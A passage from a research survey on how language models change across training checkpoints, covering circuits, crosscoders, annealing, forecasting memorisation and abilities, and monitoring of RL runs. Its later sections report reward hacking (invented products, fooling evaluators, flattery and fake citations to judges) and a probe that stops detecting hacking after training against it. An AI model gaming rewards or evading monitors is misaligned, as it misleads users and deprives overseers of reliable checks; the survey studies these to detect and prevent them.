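By the end of training, 18 neurons and the layer-13 head scored 78% for necessity and 83% for sufficiency in the 1-billion model. Yao and colleagues chose this final set partly by hand and do not regard it as the complete mechanism. They suggest that the large early circuit acts as a scaffold for the smaller one, but they have not tested this. The model did not become more accurate as the circuit shrank. It got 99.0% of pairs right at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end, and the remaining errors were in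 phrases where the second noun differed in number from the subject.

Van der Wal and colleagues had already identified two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters as outliers, because their loss spiked during training and they ended with worse benchmark scores. Yao and colleagues found that the number of neurons in the agreement circuit rose sharply at the same points in these runs, around steps 83,000 and 123,000. A loss spike can evidently accompany a lasting internal change, even though the model learned agreement long before. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions like these.

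The methods for finding circuits are unreliable, which complicates any comparison between checkpoints. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two common methods to six tasks in five finished models. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their components, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks shared 56%.

That method also found circuits that were hardly specific to their task when the components were whole heads and MLPs, since ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage. A circuit that seems to persist through training may therefore consist largely of parts that every task needs. This concern applies to the results of Tigges and colleagues, who worked with whole heads and MLPs, though less so to the heads whose particular roles they identified. Circuits made of single neurons were much more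 specific, but the important neurons varied widely between examples.

### Matching features between checkpoints

Dahiya and Blondin could trace a head back through the checkpoints because it has a fixed place in the network, as a neuron does. But researchers often want to follow a feature, such as "plural noun", which may correspond to a direction in the activations of many neurons. That direction has no label and can change as the network trains.

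A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features, which are directions in a single network's activation space, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. If researchers train a separate autoencoder for every checkpoint, feature 1,067 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 1,067 in the next. Matching features by similarity is risky because the features an autoencoder finds can vary with its own random seed, which Barez and colleagues list among the method's failure modes.

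Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, used sparse autoencoders to identify when particular concepts appear, and found clear thresholds for their appearance in both training time and model size. Knowing when a concept appears does not establish that a feature at one checkpoint developed into a feature at the next.

Crosscoders address the problem by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. The same text goes through every checkpoint, and x_c is the resulting activation vector at checkpoint c. The crosscoder combines these vectors into a single list of feature strengths f, then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from that list:

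f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

The matrices E_c and D_c are different for each checkpoint, but f is shared. Training minimises

Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖D_c,i‖

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. In the second term, D_c,i is the direction that represents feature i at checkpoint c. This term penalizes every feature in use in proportion to the length of its direction, so the length shrinks towards zero at any checkpoint where the feature doesn't help rebuild the activations. If feature 1,067 has a length of 0.1 at the first checkpoint and 0.9 at the second, it is mostly a feature of the second. The direction can differ completely between checkpoints, so the method can follow a feature that rotates.

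A crosscoder is worse at tracking a feature whose meaning changes during training, because each feature has only one strength for a given piece of text, shared by all the checkpoints. Suppose a network at first responds to the letters "man" in any word and later only to the noun. The crosscoder must either combine the two patterns in one feature or use two features, and in the second case it will look as if one feature vanished and an unrelated one appeared.

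### What crosscoders have found

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied crosscoders to three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM. They chose checkpoints where grammatical accuracy or the middle layer's activations changed markedly. For Pythia, these were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, Pythia's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90%.

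Each crosscoder covered two or three checkpoints and had 16,384 features. To see which features mattered for agreement, the team estimated how much deleting each one would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the absolute size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total over all the checkpoints. The table gives these shares for four features in Pythia.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
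|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The letters "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the models developed increasingly abstract features. Early features tended to detect particular pieces of words, while later ones covered grammatical categories. Features shared by several languages also replaced some that were specific to one language.

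The "man" feature does not fit this progression, because it mattered at 1 billion tokens, hardly at all at 4 billion, and again at 286 billion. The network may have stopped using it for a while, or the crosscoder may have assigned its role to another feature at the middle checkpoint. Examining more checkpoints in between could help show which happened.

Using absolute values also hides reversals in a feature's effect. If a feature lowers the correct verb's probability at one checkpoint and raises it by the same amount at another, its share is 0.5 at both, as if its role had stayed the same. The information at the second "John" reversed its effect in this way. Keeping the sign of each effect would be a simple improvement.

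The reconstructions are reasonably accurate and usually raise the model's loss by less than 0.2. That error still matters for studying early training, because the loss of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model fell by about 0.2 between steps 2,000 and 3,000, when its preference between the two names was reversing. The team also examined only the middle layer, and labelled features by reading the text that activated them most strongly.

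In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) also used crosscoders on pretraining checkpoints, but aimed to describe features in general rather than those for a single grammatical task. Most features began to form around one point in training, and more complex ones emerged later. The researchers also linked the development of features to task performance by estimating how much each feature contributed to the model's answers.

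Ge and colleagues interpret this as a statistical learning phase followed by a feature learning phase, which agrees with the early dominance of word frequencies in other studies. Many features could also start forming at the same point because of something external to them, such as the learning-rate schedule. Changing the schedule would help test this by showing whether the point moves. Crosscoders are also designed to find sparse features, so they may represent an early network poorly if it stores statistics across many directions at once. This would exaggerate the contrast between the two phases.

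### Gaps between checkpoints and shared schedules

A change may look sudden only because it happened between two saved checkpoints. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the suppressing head's attention to the repeated name went from 0.9% to 85% between steps 2,000 and 3,000, and there are no public checkpoints in between. Dahiya and Blondin also used a separate run with a checkpoint every 50 steps around the transition. In that run, a set of copying heads first had a clearly harmful effect at step 1,800, accuracy was lowest at step 2,850, and a set of suppressing heads first had a clearly helpful effect at step 6,000.

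Studying only a sample of the saved checkpoints can create the same problem. Xu describes the spread of attention sinks in OLMo as a sharp transition, because their share of all heads rose from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints in the sample. Those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire training run, so the increase could have been gradual. Xu saw a more gradual rise in Pythia, where the sampled checkpoints from the first 80 billion tokens were at most 59 billion tokens apart.

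Repeated runs are the best check on whether an event is accidental, but no Pythia model above 410 million parameters has repeated runs, so the detailed results on the 1-billion model, including its final agreement circuit, come from one run. Even ten runs cannot rule out the learning-rate schedule as a cause if they all use the same schedule.

Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), some of the first work on Pythia's checkpoints, describes a shift in the distribution of attention weights at around step 20,000, from a bell curve to a distribution with more extreme values. Several other statistics changed direction between steps 20,000 and 40,000. The researchers suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused one of these changes but could not tell. Finding the same timing in several model sizes does not settle whether the schedule is the cause if all of them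 followed a schedule of the same shape. Training a model with a different schedule would be a better test.

### The jump at the end of training

The learning rate also complicates comparisons between an intermediate checkpoint and the finished model. Many developers end pretraining with an anneal, a short stage in which they lower the learning rate and often switch to carefully chosen data. Li and Subramani compared ten checkpoints from OLMo-2-1B, which trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Eight came from the main stage and two from separate anneals of about 51 billion tokens each.

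| Task | Accuracy before the anneal | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2% | 37% |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 27% | 60% |
| Copying a colour named in the prompt | 38% | 98% |

Accuracy on these tasks stayed near chance for most of the main stage, and the anneal used only about 1.3% as many tokens as that stage. The data and the learning rate changed together for the anneal, which may explain the improvement. A researcher with only the last main-stage checkpoint and the finished model might instead conclude that the abilities emerged suddenly after a long period of training.

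Li and Subramani think the data is the likely cause, because the text chosen for an anneal often resembles benchmark tasks. The format of the tasks offers some support for this, since the science questions and the colour task are both multiple choice, and learning to answer in the expected form could have improved both at once. In that case, some of the increase on the science questions would come from a new way of expressing knowledge the model already had.

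A lower learning rate probably contributed too, since the *EvoLM* models that had completed their learning rate schedules beat checkpoints with the same amount of training. How much it contributed is hard to infer from accuracy alone, because a small reduction in noise can change many answers if the model usually rates the correct answer only slightly less likely than a wrong one.

No experiment on OLMo-2-1B separates the effect of the chosen data from the effect of the falling learning rate. A suitable experiment would continue training from the last main-stage checkpoint in four runs, one for each combination of original or chosen data and steady or falling learning rate, with the same number of additional tokens in each. Testing each change alone would not be enough, because the benefit of the chosen data might depend on lowering the rate.

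The anneal seems to affect mechanisms as well as scores. On indirect object identification, Li and Subramani compared ablating the model's circuit with ablating an equally large random set of components. Ablating the circuit removed an additional 50% to 70% of the model's original accuracy during most of the main stage, but only an additional 9% to 13% after the anneals. The model may have come to rely on other components, although the comparison is rough because the model has only 272 heads and MLPs, and removing even random ones does considerable harm.

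For the same reason, a circuit that differs between an intermediate checkpoint and the finished model may have changed during the anneal rather than during the long stage before it. Comparing checkpoints from the same stage reduces the risk of confusing the two. Researchers could also briefly train each checkpoint on the original data with a falling learning rate before measuring it. If each of these runs were as long as one of OLMo-2-1B's anneals, ten checkpoints would take about 13% as many tokens as the original run.

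## Using a training run to forecast and prevent bad behaviour

Studies of saved checkpoints mostly explain runs that have already finished. A developer with a run in progress wants to know how it will turn out, and whether there is still time to change it. Developers can already predict the loss from smaller runs, and Biderman and colleagues note in their 2026 position paper that labs use such predictions to spot problems early. There is much less evidence that anyone can predict a model's behaviour.

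How much a successful forecast proves depends on when someone made it. An advance forecast is made before anyone knows the outcome, while in a backtest the outcome already exists but the researchers keep it out of the calculation. A pattern found afterwards, like the matches between LLC stages and other changes in a network, is weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for early warnings inside networks, including the evidence from progress measures, was found afterwards.

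### Which texts a model will memorise

Language models can repeat parts of their training data word for word, which is a problem if the data contains private information. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) imagined an engineer who wants to know, before paying for a full training run, whether the model will memorise certain sensitive passages. They gave Pythia models the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly.

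The researchers then ran a backtest in which they predicted that the finished model would memorise any sequence that a smaller model or an early checkpoint had memorised. Precision is the share of these predictions that were correct, and recall is the share of the finished model's memorised sequences that the method predicted. Recall matters more to the engineer, because a false alarm only wastes a cheap trial run, while a miss can lead to an expensive model that leaks private data.

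The table gives results for the 12-billion-parameter model. The compute figures are estimates based on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens.

| Predictor | Cost relative to the full run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70-million model | 0.6% | 96% | 20% |
| Finished 410-million model | 3% | 94% | 40% |
| Finished 1.4-billion model | 12% | 93% | 55% |
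| Checkpoint of the 12-billion model | 16% | 92% | 50% |
| Finished 6.9-billion model | 58% | 88% | 80% |
| Checkpoint of the 12-billion model | 58% | 91% | 71% |
| Checkpoint of the 12-billion model | 86% | 94% | 92% |

If even a tiny model memorises a passage, the large one almost certainly will. But when a trial that uses little compute shows no memorisation, that is only weak evidence that the full model won't memorise the passage. If the finished model memorises 1,000 sensitive passages, the checkpoint saved after 16% of the training compute would miss about 500 of them. The team concluded that neither small models nor early checkpoints are reliable predictors unless the trial uses a sizable fraction of the full run's compute. An earlier draft of the paper had reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of a coding error.

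The 2026 position paper cites this research as showing that checkpoints predict memorisation better than smaller finished models. That is true only of late checkpoints, which take more compute. At 58% of the full compute budget, the finished smaller model has higher recall than the large model's checkpoint. The comparison is slightly uneven because the checkpoint results cover only the first 23 million sequences, but the 2023 paper also found that, above about 10% of the full budget, the smallest model trained with a given amount of compute was the best predictor.

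Later research helps explain why early checkpoints miss so much. Biderman and colleagues cite findings that memorisation rises sharply at the end of training and that models gradually forget earlier text unless they see it again. They also report that text is more likely to be memorised if it comes later in training. This weakens the 2023 paper's suggestion that engineers put sensitive passages at the start of a trial run to get an early answer. If those passages come near the end of the real run, the trial could underestimate the risk that the model will memorise them.

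*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports more than 80% accuracy at predicting whether a model has memorised individual tokens. However, the predictor uses the trained model's internal vectors, so it can't help decide whether to train that model. Forecasting which sequences a large model will memorise remains an open problem.

### When an ability will appear

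Forecasting a new ability is difficult because all the existing models may score no better than chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) addressed this by fine-tuning weak models on examples of a task, which can raise their scores above chance. With more examples, even weaker models can beat chance. The team measured how the capability needed to beat chance changes with the number of examples, then extrapolated to forecast how capable a model must be to do so with almost none.

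They describe a model's score as

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the ability starts to appear. Suppose B is 25%, E is 1.8 and A is 100 percentage points per unit of loss. A model with a loss of 1.9 scores 25%, and one with a loss of 1.7 scores 35%. Fine-tuning moves E to a higher loss, so the ability appears in weaker models. With D fine-tuning examples, the team models this as

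E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The forecast has three steps:

1. Take checkpoints from a single run of a small model and fine-tune copies of each on different amounts of task data.
2. Fit A, B, k, α and C to all the scores together.
3. Set D to the handful of examples that a user would put in a prompt, and read off E.

Models of different sizes but equal pretraining loss performed about equally well, so intermediate checkpoints from one run could replace a series of separately trained models, which would save a lot of computation.

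For the backtest, the team fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and compared the forecasts with existing 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tasks, the predicted E was well within 0.1 of the true value. The team then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked.

| Task | Compute at emergence, relative to the best model used for the forecast |
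|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The claim of forecasting at four times the compute therefore holds for two of the four tasks. On the mathematics task, the forecast succeeded, but another made from slightly later checkpoints failed. The team also compared possible formulas for E(D) on the same four tasks, so the chosen formula may do less well on new tasks.

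The tolerance of 0.1 is also fairly generous for large models. In a separate forecast for LLaMA 2, the team equated reducing the loss by 0.15 with increasing the model from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. Near that size, an error just under 0.1 could mean misjudging the number of parameters by a factor of two or more. The same error matters less for small models, because their loss falls further with each doubling in size.

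The team made the LLaMA 2 forecast in advance, when the existing models solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. They predicted that the ability to solve these problems would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check the prediction because there was no larger LLaMA 2 model trained on the same data.

To forecast a dangerous ability with this method, researchers would need a test for the ability and a set of training examples, and they would have to fine-tune models to be better at it. The method also does not forecast whether a model will use the ability. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up the development of an ability or reveals one that the model already has.

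### Reward hacking between checkpoints

During reinforcement learning, a model can learn to get a higher reward without doing what its developers wanted. This is called reward hacking, and several teams have looked for signs of it in training runs.

In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026), a model learned to answer medical questions while a second model checked its answers. With a strong checker, the checker's reward levelled off at about step 50. Answers got much shorter at about step 60, the model made fewer searches from about step 110, and its language drifted at about step 140. None of this happened with a weaker checker. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares the main direction of the weight updates at checkpoint 20 with that at checkpoint 80. The similarity between them was about 0.8 in a clean run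 and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with reward hacking.

Both patterns might be useful as warnings, but the researchers found them in runs whose outcomes they already knew. Comparing one good run with one bad run also can't show how often the same changes occur in harmless runs. EleutherAI hopes to predict reward hacking by estimating how often it occurs and following the trend. The frequency is hard to estimate because many different outputs count as hacks, but even a biased estimate could help if it rises early enough.

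Finding out when a problem grew may not explain why it grew. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that a gap in one model's effort on safety research had grown during reinforcement learning, but it did not find the exact cause.

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) tried to predict reward hacking from earlier measurements. The models were about the size of GPT-2, and their reward came from a network trained on human preferences. Abahana compared replies to the same prompt at neighbouring checkpoints, using a Claude model as an independent judge of helpfulness. When asked about tax software, one model first named TurboTax and H&R Block, but 200 steps later it recommended invented products called "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward rose, while the judge's score fell from 6 to 2 out of 10.

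| Reward | Judge's score | Abahana's label | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 100 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 127 |
| Down | Down | Optimization collapse | 99 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 122 |

In the other 1,472 comparisons, at least one of the two scores stayed the same. In 3 of 12 training settings, some individual prompts showed reward hacking that did not appear in the average scores.

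A statistical model then used measurements from the earlier checkpoint to predict which comparisons would show reward hacking. Its ROC-AUC was 0.82, meaning it gave a random comparison with reward hacking a higher risk score than a random one without it 82% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Most alarms were false because reward hacking was rare. The reported precision of 16.7% and recall of 78.9% correspond to about 180 alarms in the test set, of which 30 were correct, and 8 missed cases.

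Even this may overstate how informative the measurements are about training. The four classes in the table are nearly the same size, as they would be if both scores mostly moved at random. Random movement would also be partly predictable, because an unusually high or low score tends to be followed by one closer to the average. The statistical model's largest coefficient gave a higher risk to replies that the judge had scored highly, and the model also gave a higher risk to replies with a low reward, as one would expect from chance alone.

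Comparisons from the same prompts and runs also appeared in both the training and test data. More than a quarter of the comparisons came from settings with no reward hacking, so recognising those settings would improve the result. Abahana recommends using the predictions only to choose which outputs to examine more closely. A better test would predict reward hacking in a new run and score each reply several times to reduce noise.

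### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as code with security holes, can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A developer who tests the model only on code might miss the wider change, so measuring the model's general character could be useful.

Persona vectors are one such measure. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers can start with a written description of a trait, such as malice or sycophancy, and automatically find a corresponding direction in the model's activations. A common way to compute a direction of this kind is

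v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

During fine-tuning, researchers can track how far the activations move along v:

movement at step t = ⟨h_t − h_0, v⟩ / ‖v‖

Here h_t is the average activation at step t on a fixed set of prompts. Movement along a persona vector correlates strongly with changes in the corresponding trait. Researchers can also limit these changes by adding the vector to the activations during fine-tuning. This may work because the model can then fit the data without changing its weights as much in that direction.

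Researchers can also use persona vectors before fine-tuning starts, by measuring which training examples point along v. This flags whole datasets and single examples that are likely to produce the trait. The forecast comes from the data and the starting model, so it doesn't require a training trajectory. Tracking v during the run is most useful if the data looked harmless in advance. However, a strong correlation doesn't show that the vector moves before the behaviour changes. Researchers also have to think of a trait before they can look for its vector.

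*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in reinforcement learning, training on an exploitable reward strengthens an internal precursor of reward hacking before the hacking becomes visible. Across checkpoints, the precursor also tracks misalignment on other kinds of tasks. The paper proposes it as a candidate early warning, but a convincing test would set an alarm level in advance and apply it to new runs, including harmless ones.

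### Removing the data beforehand

The most direct way to prevent a model from learning something is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on three models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens with different data filtering. Barez and colleagues report that filtering out text related to biological hazards kept the models from acquiring the targeted knowledge. Fine-tuning also had difficulty restoring it, whereas methods that try to remove knowledge after training may only suppress it.

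This experiment is some of the strongest evidence that changing pretraining can prevent an unwanted ability, but it made little use of training trajectories. The researchers chose the filters before training began and could judge the result by comparing finished models. They needed to know which text gives a network the ability, not when or how the network learns it. The experiment supports Biderman and colleagues' view that prevention can work better than later repairs, but it doesn't show that watching a run makes prevention easier.

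Research on training may become more useful where the effects of data are hard to predict from its content. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which deleting some people's personal information made a model memorise more of the information that remained, and adding one person's information increased memorisation of other people's by about 7.5 times. A model can also pick up another model's bias from number sequences that the other model generated. Filters that check only for harmful content would miss these effects.

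The order of the training data can matter too. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, a model that learned one task before another used more separate circuits for them, and researchers could then train it to refuse one task with less effect on the other. This suggests that knowing how circuits form could help researchers design training, although the approach has not yet been shown to work at the scale of the filtering experiments.

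### Monitoring and correcting a run

Barez and colleagues set out a procedure for changing a run that is already under way:

1. **Monitor** a behaviour or internal measure at each checkpoint.
2. **Set a limit** in advance, and decide what to do if the run crosses it.
3. **Intervene** by changing the data or training method, possibly after returning to an earlier checkpoint.
4. **Test again**, both to see whether the change worked and to check that the problem doesn't return.

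They say that no published system carries out the whole procedure at scale, although persona vectors illustrate the steps for fine-tuning. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) also come close for fine-tuning. They trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to produce answers that another model would rate highly, and used a monitor to look for answers that scored well because of their format, such as headings and bullet points.

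The monitor changes an answer's format while keeping its content, then changes its content while keeping its format, and measures how far the score drops each time:

G = drop from changing format / (drop from changing format + drop from changing content)

For a good summary, the drops were 0.08 and 0.15, so G was about 0.35. The team used separate examples labelled by people to set the alarm threshold at 0.6. Another part of the monitor checked whether the judge's scores still agreed with human ratings. In one set of runs, the correlation between the two fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the monitor raised an alarm at the fourth one.

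Across the experiments, the alarm typically came three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. The system then penalised the suspicious formatting, switched judges or filtered the data. People preferred the resulting model's answers 60.4% of the time, compared with 52.1% without these interventions. About 72% of alarms were correct, and the monitor caught about 75% of cases. The paper's headline figures are slightly higher, but they match the results for its best single combination of task and judge.

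This is good evidence that monitoring, a preset limit and an intervention can work together during fine-tuning. It is less clear how much the early warning contributed. A developer could simply penalise formatting from the first step, so the warning is useful only insofar as it improves on that policy. The format test alone caught only 11% to 18% of cases in which the model exploited the judge through confident falsehoods, flattery or invented citations. Comparing the judge's ratings with human ratings caught most of them.

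Another response is to stop the run early. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy collapsed late in training while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to make the evaluator approve wrong answers. Stopping when validation accuracy fell would have avoided the collapse but left the evaluator just as easy to fool. Including correct answers for 1% of the prompts stabilised training without requiring a forecast.

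Testing again can be difficult because the intervention can damage the monitor. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a run in which training penalised outputs that a probe flagged as reward hacking, with the probe set to raise many false alarms. The model never hacked the reward, but its internal representations gradually shifted, and by step 400 the probe flagged almost nothing. Tests on known examples suggested that the probe would probably misclassify real reward hacking later in the run.

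A lack of warnings from a monitor can therefore mean that the model is behaving well or that the monitor has stopped working. Developers need to keep testing the monitor on known examples of the behaviour, and to use a second measure that isn't used in training. For pretraining, nobody has yet published a run in which researchers forecast an unfamiliar harmful behaviour, changed the training because of the forecast, and showed that the behaviour didn't appear through the end of the run.
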